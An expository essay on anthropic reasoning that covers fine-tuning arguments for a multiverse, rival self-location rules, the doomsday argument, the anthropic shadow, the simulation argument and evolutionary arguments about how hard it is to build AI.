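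In one model of fine-tuning, there is a 2/3 probability of a single universe and a 1/3 probability of four. Each universe is a room that has a 1/10 chance of containing a person and is equally likely to be black, white, red or green. You find yourself in a black room, where the color stands for all the ordinary details of what you observe.

Under compartmentalized conditionalization, you need the probability that somebody is in a black room. This is 1/10 × 1/4 = 0.025 for one universe and 1 − 0.975⁴ ≈ 0.096 for four. The Bayes factor in favour of four is therefore about 3.85. Under self-indication, you need the expected number of people in black rooms, which is 0.025 for one universe and 0.1 for four, so the factor is 4. Under self-sampling, the expected fraction of people in black rooms is 1/4 in both cases, provided there are any people. This fraction cancels, so the factor depends only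 on the probability that anybody exists, which is 0.1 for one universe and about 0.344 for four, giving about 3.44.

| Rule | Bayes factor if life is guaranteed | Bayes factor if life has a 1/10 chance | General formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized conditionalization | 2.73 | 3.85 | (1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ) / pq |
| Self-indication | 4 | 4 | n |
| Self-sampling | 1 | 3.44 | (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / p |

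Here n is the number of universes in the multiverse, p is the chance that a universe contains life, and q is the chance that a given observer has your evidence. All three rules raise the probability of four universes from 33% to between 63% and 67%, so they conflict with White's answer to this central question.

Self-sampling and self-indication support the multiverse for different reasons. The self-sampling formula never gives more than 1/p, the limit in Bostrom's Case 3b, and it gives the multiverse no support without fine-tuning. Under self-indication, the support has no upper limit and doesn't depend on fine-tuning. Making life ten times rarer divides the expected number of observers by ten on both hypotheses, so their ratio is still 4.

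White objected in his postscript that fine-tuning plays no part in this kind of argument. He also claimed that fine-tuning would weaken the argument, but he was wrong about that, because the ratio is constant. Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell nevertheless concede his main point. Anyone who relies on self-indication has an argument for many universes that doesn't depend on fine-tuning.

### Could a better rule rescue White?

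All three rules have serious faults, so a better rule might give a different answer. Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell prove two theorems that make this look unlikely. The first rests on four assumptions.

1. Universes are independent, and each has the same chances of turning out one way or another however many there are.
2. Universes that are exactly alike inside give their inhabitants the same evidence.
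3. You can rule out worlds with no observers.
4. Your evidence does not favour one world over another if their inhabited universes match in every way that matters as evidence. Extra empty universes therefore make no difference.

It follows that any number of universes above one and below 1/p gains probability relative to a single universe. If p is one in a billion, this covers every number from two to just under a billion. The proof is simplest for two universes. The chance that exactly one of them is inhabited is 2p(1 − p), which is greater than p, the chance that a single universe is inhabited, as long as p is less than a half. Given that exactly one universe is inhabited, you can't tell from your evidence whether there is also an empty one. So the two-universe hypothesis gains probability, because exactly one inhabited universe is more likely if there are two.

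The second theorem removes the upper limit by adding a fifth assumption, that your evidence would not favour one universe over many if every universe were inhabited. The Bayes factor is then at least (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)/p, the same as for self-sampling in the model. The fifth assumption can fail. Under self-sampling, for instance, an unusually small population in our universe would be evidence that it is the only one. But this is little help to White, because he would have to say that our evidence would count against a multiverse if life were guaranteed. If other universes are irrelevant to ours, it should not count either way.

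The first assumption is an idealisation, though White makes it too. For example, if a God insisted on life somewhere but did not care how many universes there were, a lone universe would be much more likely to permit life than any one member of a multiverse. The theorems also start from prior probabilities for general descriptions, such as "there are four universes and one is inhabited", rather than for statements about this universe, so someone who thinks the argument needs statements about this universe can still object.

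### What the rules cost

Under compartmentalized conditionalization, almost anything you experience is overwhelming evidence for a vast world. Suppose there are either 10¹⁰⁰ universes or just one, and you give the larger number a one-in-a-million probability. You then read a 410-page book of random letters, like those in Jorge Luis Borges's story about a library of all possible books. Your evidence is that somebody, somewhere, reads exactly this text, which is nearly 10¹⁰⁰ times as probable with 10¹⁰⁰ universes as with one. After reading it, you should think the chance of a single universe is about one in 10⁹⁴, and reading a history of the Napoleonic wars instead would have much the same effect.

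The rule also gives the wrong answer in simple cases. Suppose a fair coin determines which lights three people see. If it lands heads, one person sees red and two see green. If it lands tails, two see red and one sees green. If you are one of the three and you see red, you should consider tails twice as probable as heads. Under this rule, however, you have learned nothing about the coin, because somebody was going to see red either way.

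Self-indication gives the right answer about the coin, but it also favours vast worlds on the evidence of your existence alone. Suppose two theories fit all the data equally well, and one implies a trillion times as many observers in your position as the other. Under self-indication, you should favour it by a trillion to one. Bostrom calls this the problem of the presumptuous philosopher, after an imaginary philosopher who tells physicists which theory is true before they have done the experiment. Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell are unhappy with this result but don't think it is decisive against self-indication, since it makes some sense that you are more likely to exist if there are more people.

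Self-sampling avoids both results, but you have to decide who counts as an observer, which is called the reference class problem. Whether you include pangolins, ants, ant colonies or supercomputers can change the probabilities. In the example with three worlds, suppose the occupant of the third world's white room is a pangolin. If pangolins count, the first world has a probability of 3/5. If they don't, it has a probability of 1/2. The other two rules avoid this problem because observers whose evidence differs from yours don't affect the probabilities they give. Self-sampling also leads to the doomsday argument, that humanity will probably die out sooner than we would otherwise think.

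### Does fine-tuning add anything to existence?

Kenny Boyce defends White with a more general framework that covers words such as "this" and "here" as well as "I". In *Fine Tuning Indexical Evidence*, he takes up a suggestion by Kai Draper, Paul Draper and Joel Pust. They read White as taking the existence of our universe for granted and asking only whether its fine-tuning is further evidence for a multiverse.

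In Boyce's model, one fair coin decides whether Room 1 exists and another decides whether Room 2 exists. Each room that exists contains a sleeper, who wakes only if their own pair of dice comes up double six. Jane wakes up but doesn't know which sleeper she is. The probability that both rooms exist starts at 1/4. Boyce averages over the people Jane might be and the worlds she might be in, and finds that "this room exists" raises the probability to 1/2. Adding "I am awake in this room" leaves it at 1/2, so the double six is no further evidence that both rooms exist.

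That result is expected, because the average is a form of self-indication. Under Boyce's versions of the other two rules, Jane's full evidence brings the probability to about 0.4965, slightly less than if she had known only that this room existed. Boyce concludes that a good argument for a multiverse might start from the existence of our universe, but probably not from its fine-tuning.

However, a multiverse theorist might not mind, given his numbers. Under those two rules, the final probability that there are two rooms would be 1/3 if every sleeper were certain to wake, but it is nearly 1/2 when waking requires a double six. So the need for luck does affect how confident Jane should be that there are two rooms, whether we attribute the change to the room's existence or to her waking up in it.

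In *On Essentialist and Anti-Essentialist Replies to the This-Universe Objection*, Boyce argues that fine-tuning is not evidence for a multiverse on any view of identity. If our universe could not have had different constants, then once we know it exists, its fine-tuning is certain with or without other universes. If we could have lived in a different universe, we are like marbles in an urn, and the chance that a particular draw produces a particular marble does not depend on how many other draws there are. On the first view, fine-tuning can't support a designer either, because it was certain anyway. Boyce repeated his conclusion about the multiverse in a December 2025 talk, *Fine-Tuning is Not Evidence for a Multiverse*.

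Ruyant (2024), in *Indexicality, Bayesian background and self-location in fine-tuning arguments for the multiverse*, argues that we can't take the existence of this universe for granted. Suppose you want to know how common lung cancer is, and you meet a man named Adam on a hospital's lung cancer ward. It would be a mistake to reason that Adam exists in any case and was more likely to be on the ward if the disease is common, so meeting him is evidence that it is. Everyone on the ward has lung cancer, and "Adam" just means the first person you met. In the same way, "this universe" means the one we find ourselves in, and whether we find ourselves in any universe may depend on how many there are.

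But Ruyant does not accept the multiverse argument either. A multiverse theory is meant to explain where the constants come from, while an ordinary single-universe theory takes them as measured values. It would be fairer to compare the multiverse theory with single-universe theories that explain the constants, including theories nobody has thought of yet. This is also a serious problem for Bostrom's conclusion, which relies on there being no simple theory of that kind. Ruyant also answers the problem of the book. Scientific models predict what will happen in a given situation, such as a roll of four dice, not just that some sequence will turn up somewhere. A multiverse does not make any particular sequence more likely on a given roll.

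### Are we random observers?

Emily Adlam argues in *Against Self-Location* (2024) that there is no rationally compelling way to assign self-locating credences. If she is right, nobody is obliged to accept any of the three rules, and there may be no definite answer to how strongly our existence supports a multiverse.

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, defend the opposite view. They think you should make predictions as if you had been picked at random from all the observers who believe exactly what you now believe about yourself and your surroundings, across all the universes a theory allows. They borrow an example from Vilenkin. At a conference, 80% of the people are wearing white hats and 20% black, and nobody can see their own. Everyone must bet £100 on the colour of their hat. If they all assume they are typical and bet on white, 80% of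 them win, but if they bet at random, only about half do. This is a good argument for a betting policy, but it is less clear that any one person should base their beliefs on it, since the people in black hats gain nothing when the others win.

The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki object that no physical process selected us at random. Azhar and colleagues reply with a story about five clones who wake up in identical rooms. Each has two numbers, one giving the order in which the clones were made and the other assigned by lot. If all five bet on the same number, exactly one wins, whichever kind of number they bet on. So it seems reasonable to assign probabilities to who you are even without a random selection. But the clones all know that there are five of them, whereas White's question is whether being a clone gives you reason to think there are more clones.

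Azhar and colleagues' rule for weighting possible universes bears more directly on this question. They weight each universe's probability by the number of people like you in it. Suppose a theory allows two possible universes. The first has a probability of 1/3 and contains one person in exactly your state of mind, who will have a heart attack tomorrow. The second has a probability of 2/3 and contains two such people, one of whom will have a heart attack tomorrow. Under their rule, your chance of a heart attack is 60%. Without the weighting, it would be 67%.

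They say this differs from self-indication, despite the resemblance, because they apply the weights only to the possible outcomes of a single theory and never use them to favour one theory over another. This restriction avoids the presumptuous philosopher problem, but it makes the results depend heavily on what counts as a single theory. If chance decides between one universe and four under a single theory, the weights favour four. But the weights do not apply to a choice between two rival theories that predict one universe and four respectively, even though the possibilities are the same.

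Azhar and colleagues also set aside the measure problem, the lack of an agreed way to count observers in an infinite universe. They apply their method only to finite universes, and expect it to work for infinite ones once physicists agree on a measure.

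## What does the same reasoning show about extinction, simulations and AI?

People use selection reasoning in at least three ways. One is to discount evidence that only survivors could have, such as a survey of retired stuntmen, which will make stunts look safer than they are. Another is to infer how many trials there were from the outcome of one, as multiverse theorists do. A third is to work out where they probably are from the make-up of a population, like the conference guests who bet that their own hats are white because most hats are.

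The this-universe objection targets inferences about the number of trials. Hacking's gambler can't infer a long night of rolls from a double six, but it does give him some reason to suspect loaded dice, since loading would have affected the roll he saw. Some arguments about extinction and AI concern the odds on each trial instead, so they could still work even if White is right about the multiverse.

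### The doomsday argument

Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell give a numerical example of the doomsday argument in *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence*. In it, only Earth has people, and a doomsday device has a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying all life there in 2200. If it doesn't go off, humanity is certain to last a billion years and spread beyond the galaxy. You know exactly who you are and what the date is.

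Only you have your evidence, and your share of all observers is billions of times larger if the device goes off. Under self-sampling, this favours doom by the same factor. If the factor is exactly a billion, the odds change from a million to one against doom to about a thousand to one in favour.

The doomsday argument infers how many people there will ever be from your place in history, rather than inferring your likely place from the make-up of the population. It doesn't treat anything as a lucky outcome of many trials, so the this-universe objection doesn't apply directly. A similar objection is that people in the distant future have no effect on whether you are alive now. Anyone who finds that decisive should reject the use of self-sampling here.

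Under self-indication, the chance of doom stays at one in a million, because exactly one observer has your evidence in either future. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) illustrate this cancellation with an example in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You discover that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under self-sampling, the probability of heads is then 100/101, because everybody would be in those rooms after heads but only 1% would be after tails. Under self-indication, you should already have thought tails a hundred times as likely as heads because you exist. Your room number shifts the odds back by the same factor, so the probability of heads returns to 50%.

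So self-indication blocks the doomsday argument with the same preference for large populations that leads to the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion. It may still give us reason to worry about extinction. We see no sign of alien civilisations, so something must usually prevent life from spreading visibly through the galaxy. Shulman and Bostrom point out that self-indication initially favours explanations that allow for many civilisations like ours, including the explanation that intelligent life is common but nearly always destroys itself before it can colonise space.

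### The anthropic shadow

Scientists estimate how often giant eruptions and asteroid impacts happen partly from the traces they left on Earth. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that these estimates are too low, because nobody would be here to study the traces of a catastrophe that had killed our ancestors. This is the stuntman problem, and it doesn't involve inferring the number of trials.

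Their simplest model has a single event, such as a huge volcanic eruption during human evolution. Suppose it had a 50% chance of happening, and that humanity had a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 such worlds, 500 have no eruption, and 50 of the other 500 survive one. So the eruption is in the past of only 50 of the 550 surviving worlds, or about 9%. If P is the probability of the catastrophe and Q is the chance of surviving it, then

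P(catastrophe | survival) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The true probability of 50% is 5.5 times the 9% that survivors would estimate. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. The paper concludes that we should have "no confidence" in historical estimates for events that would certainly wipe us out.

The effect should be largest for hazards we know about mainly from Earth's own record. It hardly matters for the risk of colliding with a black hole, which astronomers can estimate by looking at the rest of the galaxy. Ćirković and colleagues also apply it to particle colliders. Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued in 1983 that colliders were safe because cosmic rays had been striking the Earth and Moon at higher energies for 4.5 billion years without disaster. But if such a disaster would have destroyed the Earth, we could not have observed one in Earth's past.

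Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this reasoning is mistaken. If you knew that the chance of an eruption was 50% in each period, you should expect survivors to find eruptions in only about 9% of past periods. But it doesn't follow that survivors who find eruptions in 9% of periods should multiply that figure by 5.5, because they also have to consider how likely they were to survive.

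For example, suppose there have been 22 periods and two eruptions, and the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1/2 or 1/11. As before, one eruption in ten leaves survivors. Among worlds that survive, a record of exactly two eruptions is about 15 times as likely if the chance is 1/2. However, surviving all 22 periods is about 79,000 times as likely if the chance is 1/11. Together, these two facts favour 1/11 by a factor of about 5,000. Two heads in 22 tosses of a coin of unknown bias would favour 1/11 by the same factor. The record is therefore a fair guide to the true rate, provided it is long enough.

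Thomas compares this to a dog that sometimes barks when a coin lands heads. Once you have counted the heads, you learn nothing more about the coin by noticing that the dog never barked.

One difference is that the person tossing the coin would have existed anyway, whereas we would not have survived a fatal eruption. Thomas answers this with a story about Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives safely on Mars. Jill could have seen a dead Earth, so she can clearly treat the survival of life there as evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same history, and Thomas sees no reason why also knowing that he is Jack should change his estimate of the eruption rate.

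This is convincing for one planet, but less so if there are a great many. Suppose that on one theory 90% of planets with life avoid catastrophe for long enough to produce observers, and on another only 0.1% do. Earth was then 900 times as likely to survive on the first theory as on the second. If we take Earth as given, in the way White takes α as given, its survival is strong evidence for the safer theory, and self-indication gives the same result. But if we use self-sampling, with a reference class of only observers who evolved on planets like Earth, our survival is no evidence for either theory, because all of those observers will find that their own planet survived whichever theory is true.

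If every Earth had a safe Mars next to it, with observers like Jill, then on the more dangerous theory many observers would be looking at dead neighbours, and self-sampling would favour the safer theory too. We don't know of any such Martians, so someone who uses self-sampling in a large universe can still believe in the shadow, even though Thomas has shown that the usual argument for it leaves out important evidence.

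Even then, other evidence is available. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Bostrom considered events that would destroy a whole region of space. If these were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because later ones would rarely have had time to produce observers. Earth formed fairly late, about 9 billion years after the big bang. They inferred from this, at 95% confidence, that such events are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Thomas thinks they could have just used the absence of any such event here in 13.7 billion years, which gives a lower limit of about 4.5 billion years.

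Some people who accept the shadow think its direct effect is modest. In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens Earth's habitable future by a factor of ten to a hundred, which still leaves millions of years. Turchin is more worried that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, and that quite small human actions could set it off.

### The simulation argument

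Bostrom (2003) argues in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* that at least one of three claims is true:

1. Humanity will very probably go extinct before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, with far more advanced technology than ours.
2. Posthuman civilisations are extremely unlikely to run many simulations of their own evolutionary history.
3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

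The argument assumes that a mind could run on a computer as well as in a brain. If the first two claims are both false, some civilisations will run enormous numbers of simulations containing people. Suppose one in a thousand civilisations at our stage goes on to run a million simulations of its past, each with as many people as the original. Simulated histories would then outnumber real ones by a thousand to one, and about 99.9% of people with experiences like ours would live in simulations.

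Bostrom needs an indifference principle to get from this fraction to a belief about yourself. If you know what fraction of people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and have no other information about whether you do, your credence that you live in a simulation should equal that fraction.

Bostrom's simulation argument is an inference from a population to your own place in it. He bases the numbers of real and simulated people on assumptions about what future civilisations can do and will want to do, not on our good luck in existing, so the this-universe objection doesn't apply and White could accept every step. The argument doesn't establish which of the three claims is true. Someone who thinks nobody will ever choose to run such simulations has no reason to think they are in one.

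Self-indication makes it harder to stop there. Shulman and Bostrom note that it turns even a small initial credence in vast numbers of simulated people into near certainty, because those people would greatly increase the number of observers with your evidence. If you started with a one-in-a-million credence that such people outnumber everyone else like you by a trillion to one, you would end up with odds of about a million to one in favor. Unlike the original argument, this version infers the size of the population from your own existence, so anyone who shares White's doubts about such inferences can object to it and still accept the original.

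The main objection to Bostrom's own version is that our beliefs about ourselves should not follow population statistics. Most people live in Asia, but if you can see the Eiffel Tower from your window, you should not conclude that you probably live there too. Bostrom answers that the principle applies only when you have no information about which person you are. A critic could say that we have this information, because we see real trees and a simulated person only seems to see them. But simulated people would say the same and be wrong, so it is hard to see how this reply could reassure anyone in doubt.

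One can still deny that ignorance requires equal credences. Adam Elga defended a principle of this kind in 2004, and Brian Weatherson rejected it the following year. Thomas sides with Elga: someone who knows only that they are either Jack or Jill, he thinks, must treat the two possibilities as equally likely. If Adlam is right that no way of assigning self-locating credences is compelling, the third claim loses its support, even if nearly everyone like us is simulated.

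### Evolution and the difficulty of building AI

Hans Moravec and David Chalmers have both argued from evolution that human-level AI is feasible. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, can probably do it too. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this assumes evolution didn't need extraordinary luck. They compare a "non-hard" hypothesis, in which intelligence evolves on most planets that have life, with a "hard" one, in which it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Under either hypothesis, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet.

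The selection effect is a reason to discount our evidence, as it was with catastrophes. The this-universe objection doesn't help the sceptic, because the question is about the odds on each trial, as it was with the loaded dice. If intelligence evolves easily, Earth in particular was more likely to produce it.

Whether we should discount the evidence completely again depends on the rule. Under self-sampling, with a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, our existence does not favour either hypothesis, as long as the universe is big enough for someone to evolve under both. Under self-indication, our existence favours non-hard intelligence by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, before we look at any fossil evidence. Shulman and Bostrom remark that even if all the other evidence made hard intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable, someone using this rule should happily bet ten billion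 dollars against a cent that it was false.

Self-sampling does not require us to discount evidence of intelligence outside our own ancestry, because only among our ancestors were we bound to find it. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses went on to evolve complex brains, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also evolved their intelligence independently of us, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. These cases make it unlikely that getting from a simple nervous system to that level of intelligence takes extraordinary luck.

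There could still have been luck before or after those stages. Shulman, in slides on the same subject, says that the step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human may be very hard, or that the common ancestor may have had an unusually good brain design to build on. Nervous systems may also have been very unlikely to evolve. The absence of a second human-level species is only weak evidence that the last step was hard, since the first such species may prevent others from evolving.

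The timing of evolution is also informative. Robin Hanson imagines people who have one hour to pick a series of locks by trial and error. Some locks would normally take ten or a hundred hours, and we hear only from the people who open every lock in time. For them, each hard lock takes about the same time on average, however hard it is, because anyone who spent longer ran out of time. The time left at the end is also about as long as the time spent on each hard lock. So if plenty of time is left, there were probably few hard locks.

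A hard step in evolution is one that would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. Earth can support life for about 5.5 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion, or a fifth, remain. If intelligence requires n hard steps in sequence, the chance of completing them by time t is proportional to tⁿ. So among planets where intelligence evolves, the fraction where it does so with at least a fifth of the time left is 0.8ⁿ. This is about 21% for seven steps, but only about one in five billion for a hundred. The model also implies that more than one hard step is very unlikely to have occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

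This limits the number of hard steps, but not how hard each one was. A single step could have had odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and the timing we observe would be the same. Brandon Carter used the timing to argue that intelligence is rare. If it usually evolved much faster than it did here, we would expect to find ourselves much earlier in our planet's history. It would be a coincidence if the typical time were close to the lifetime of a star. Carter thought it more likely that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable, and that we are among the exceptions.

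Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument without destroying it. The argument has strong support under self-indication and perhaps moderate support under self-sampling, mainly because the evidence is best for the period after nervous systems appeared, which is probably the period that matters most for AI. But even if intelligence evolves easily, engineers might not be able to copy the process. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of evolving nervous systems in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, when the fastest supercomputer could perform about 10¹⁶. Engineers would need a method much more efficient than evolution, and Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much efficiency engineers could gain.

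The argument matters much less now that researchers can test AI systems directly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report fast progress in the abilities needed for AI research.
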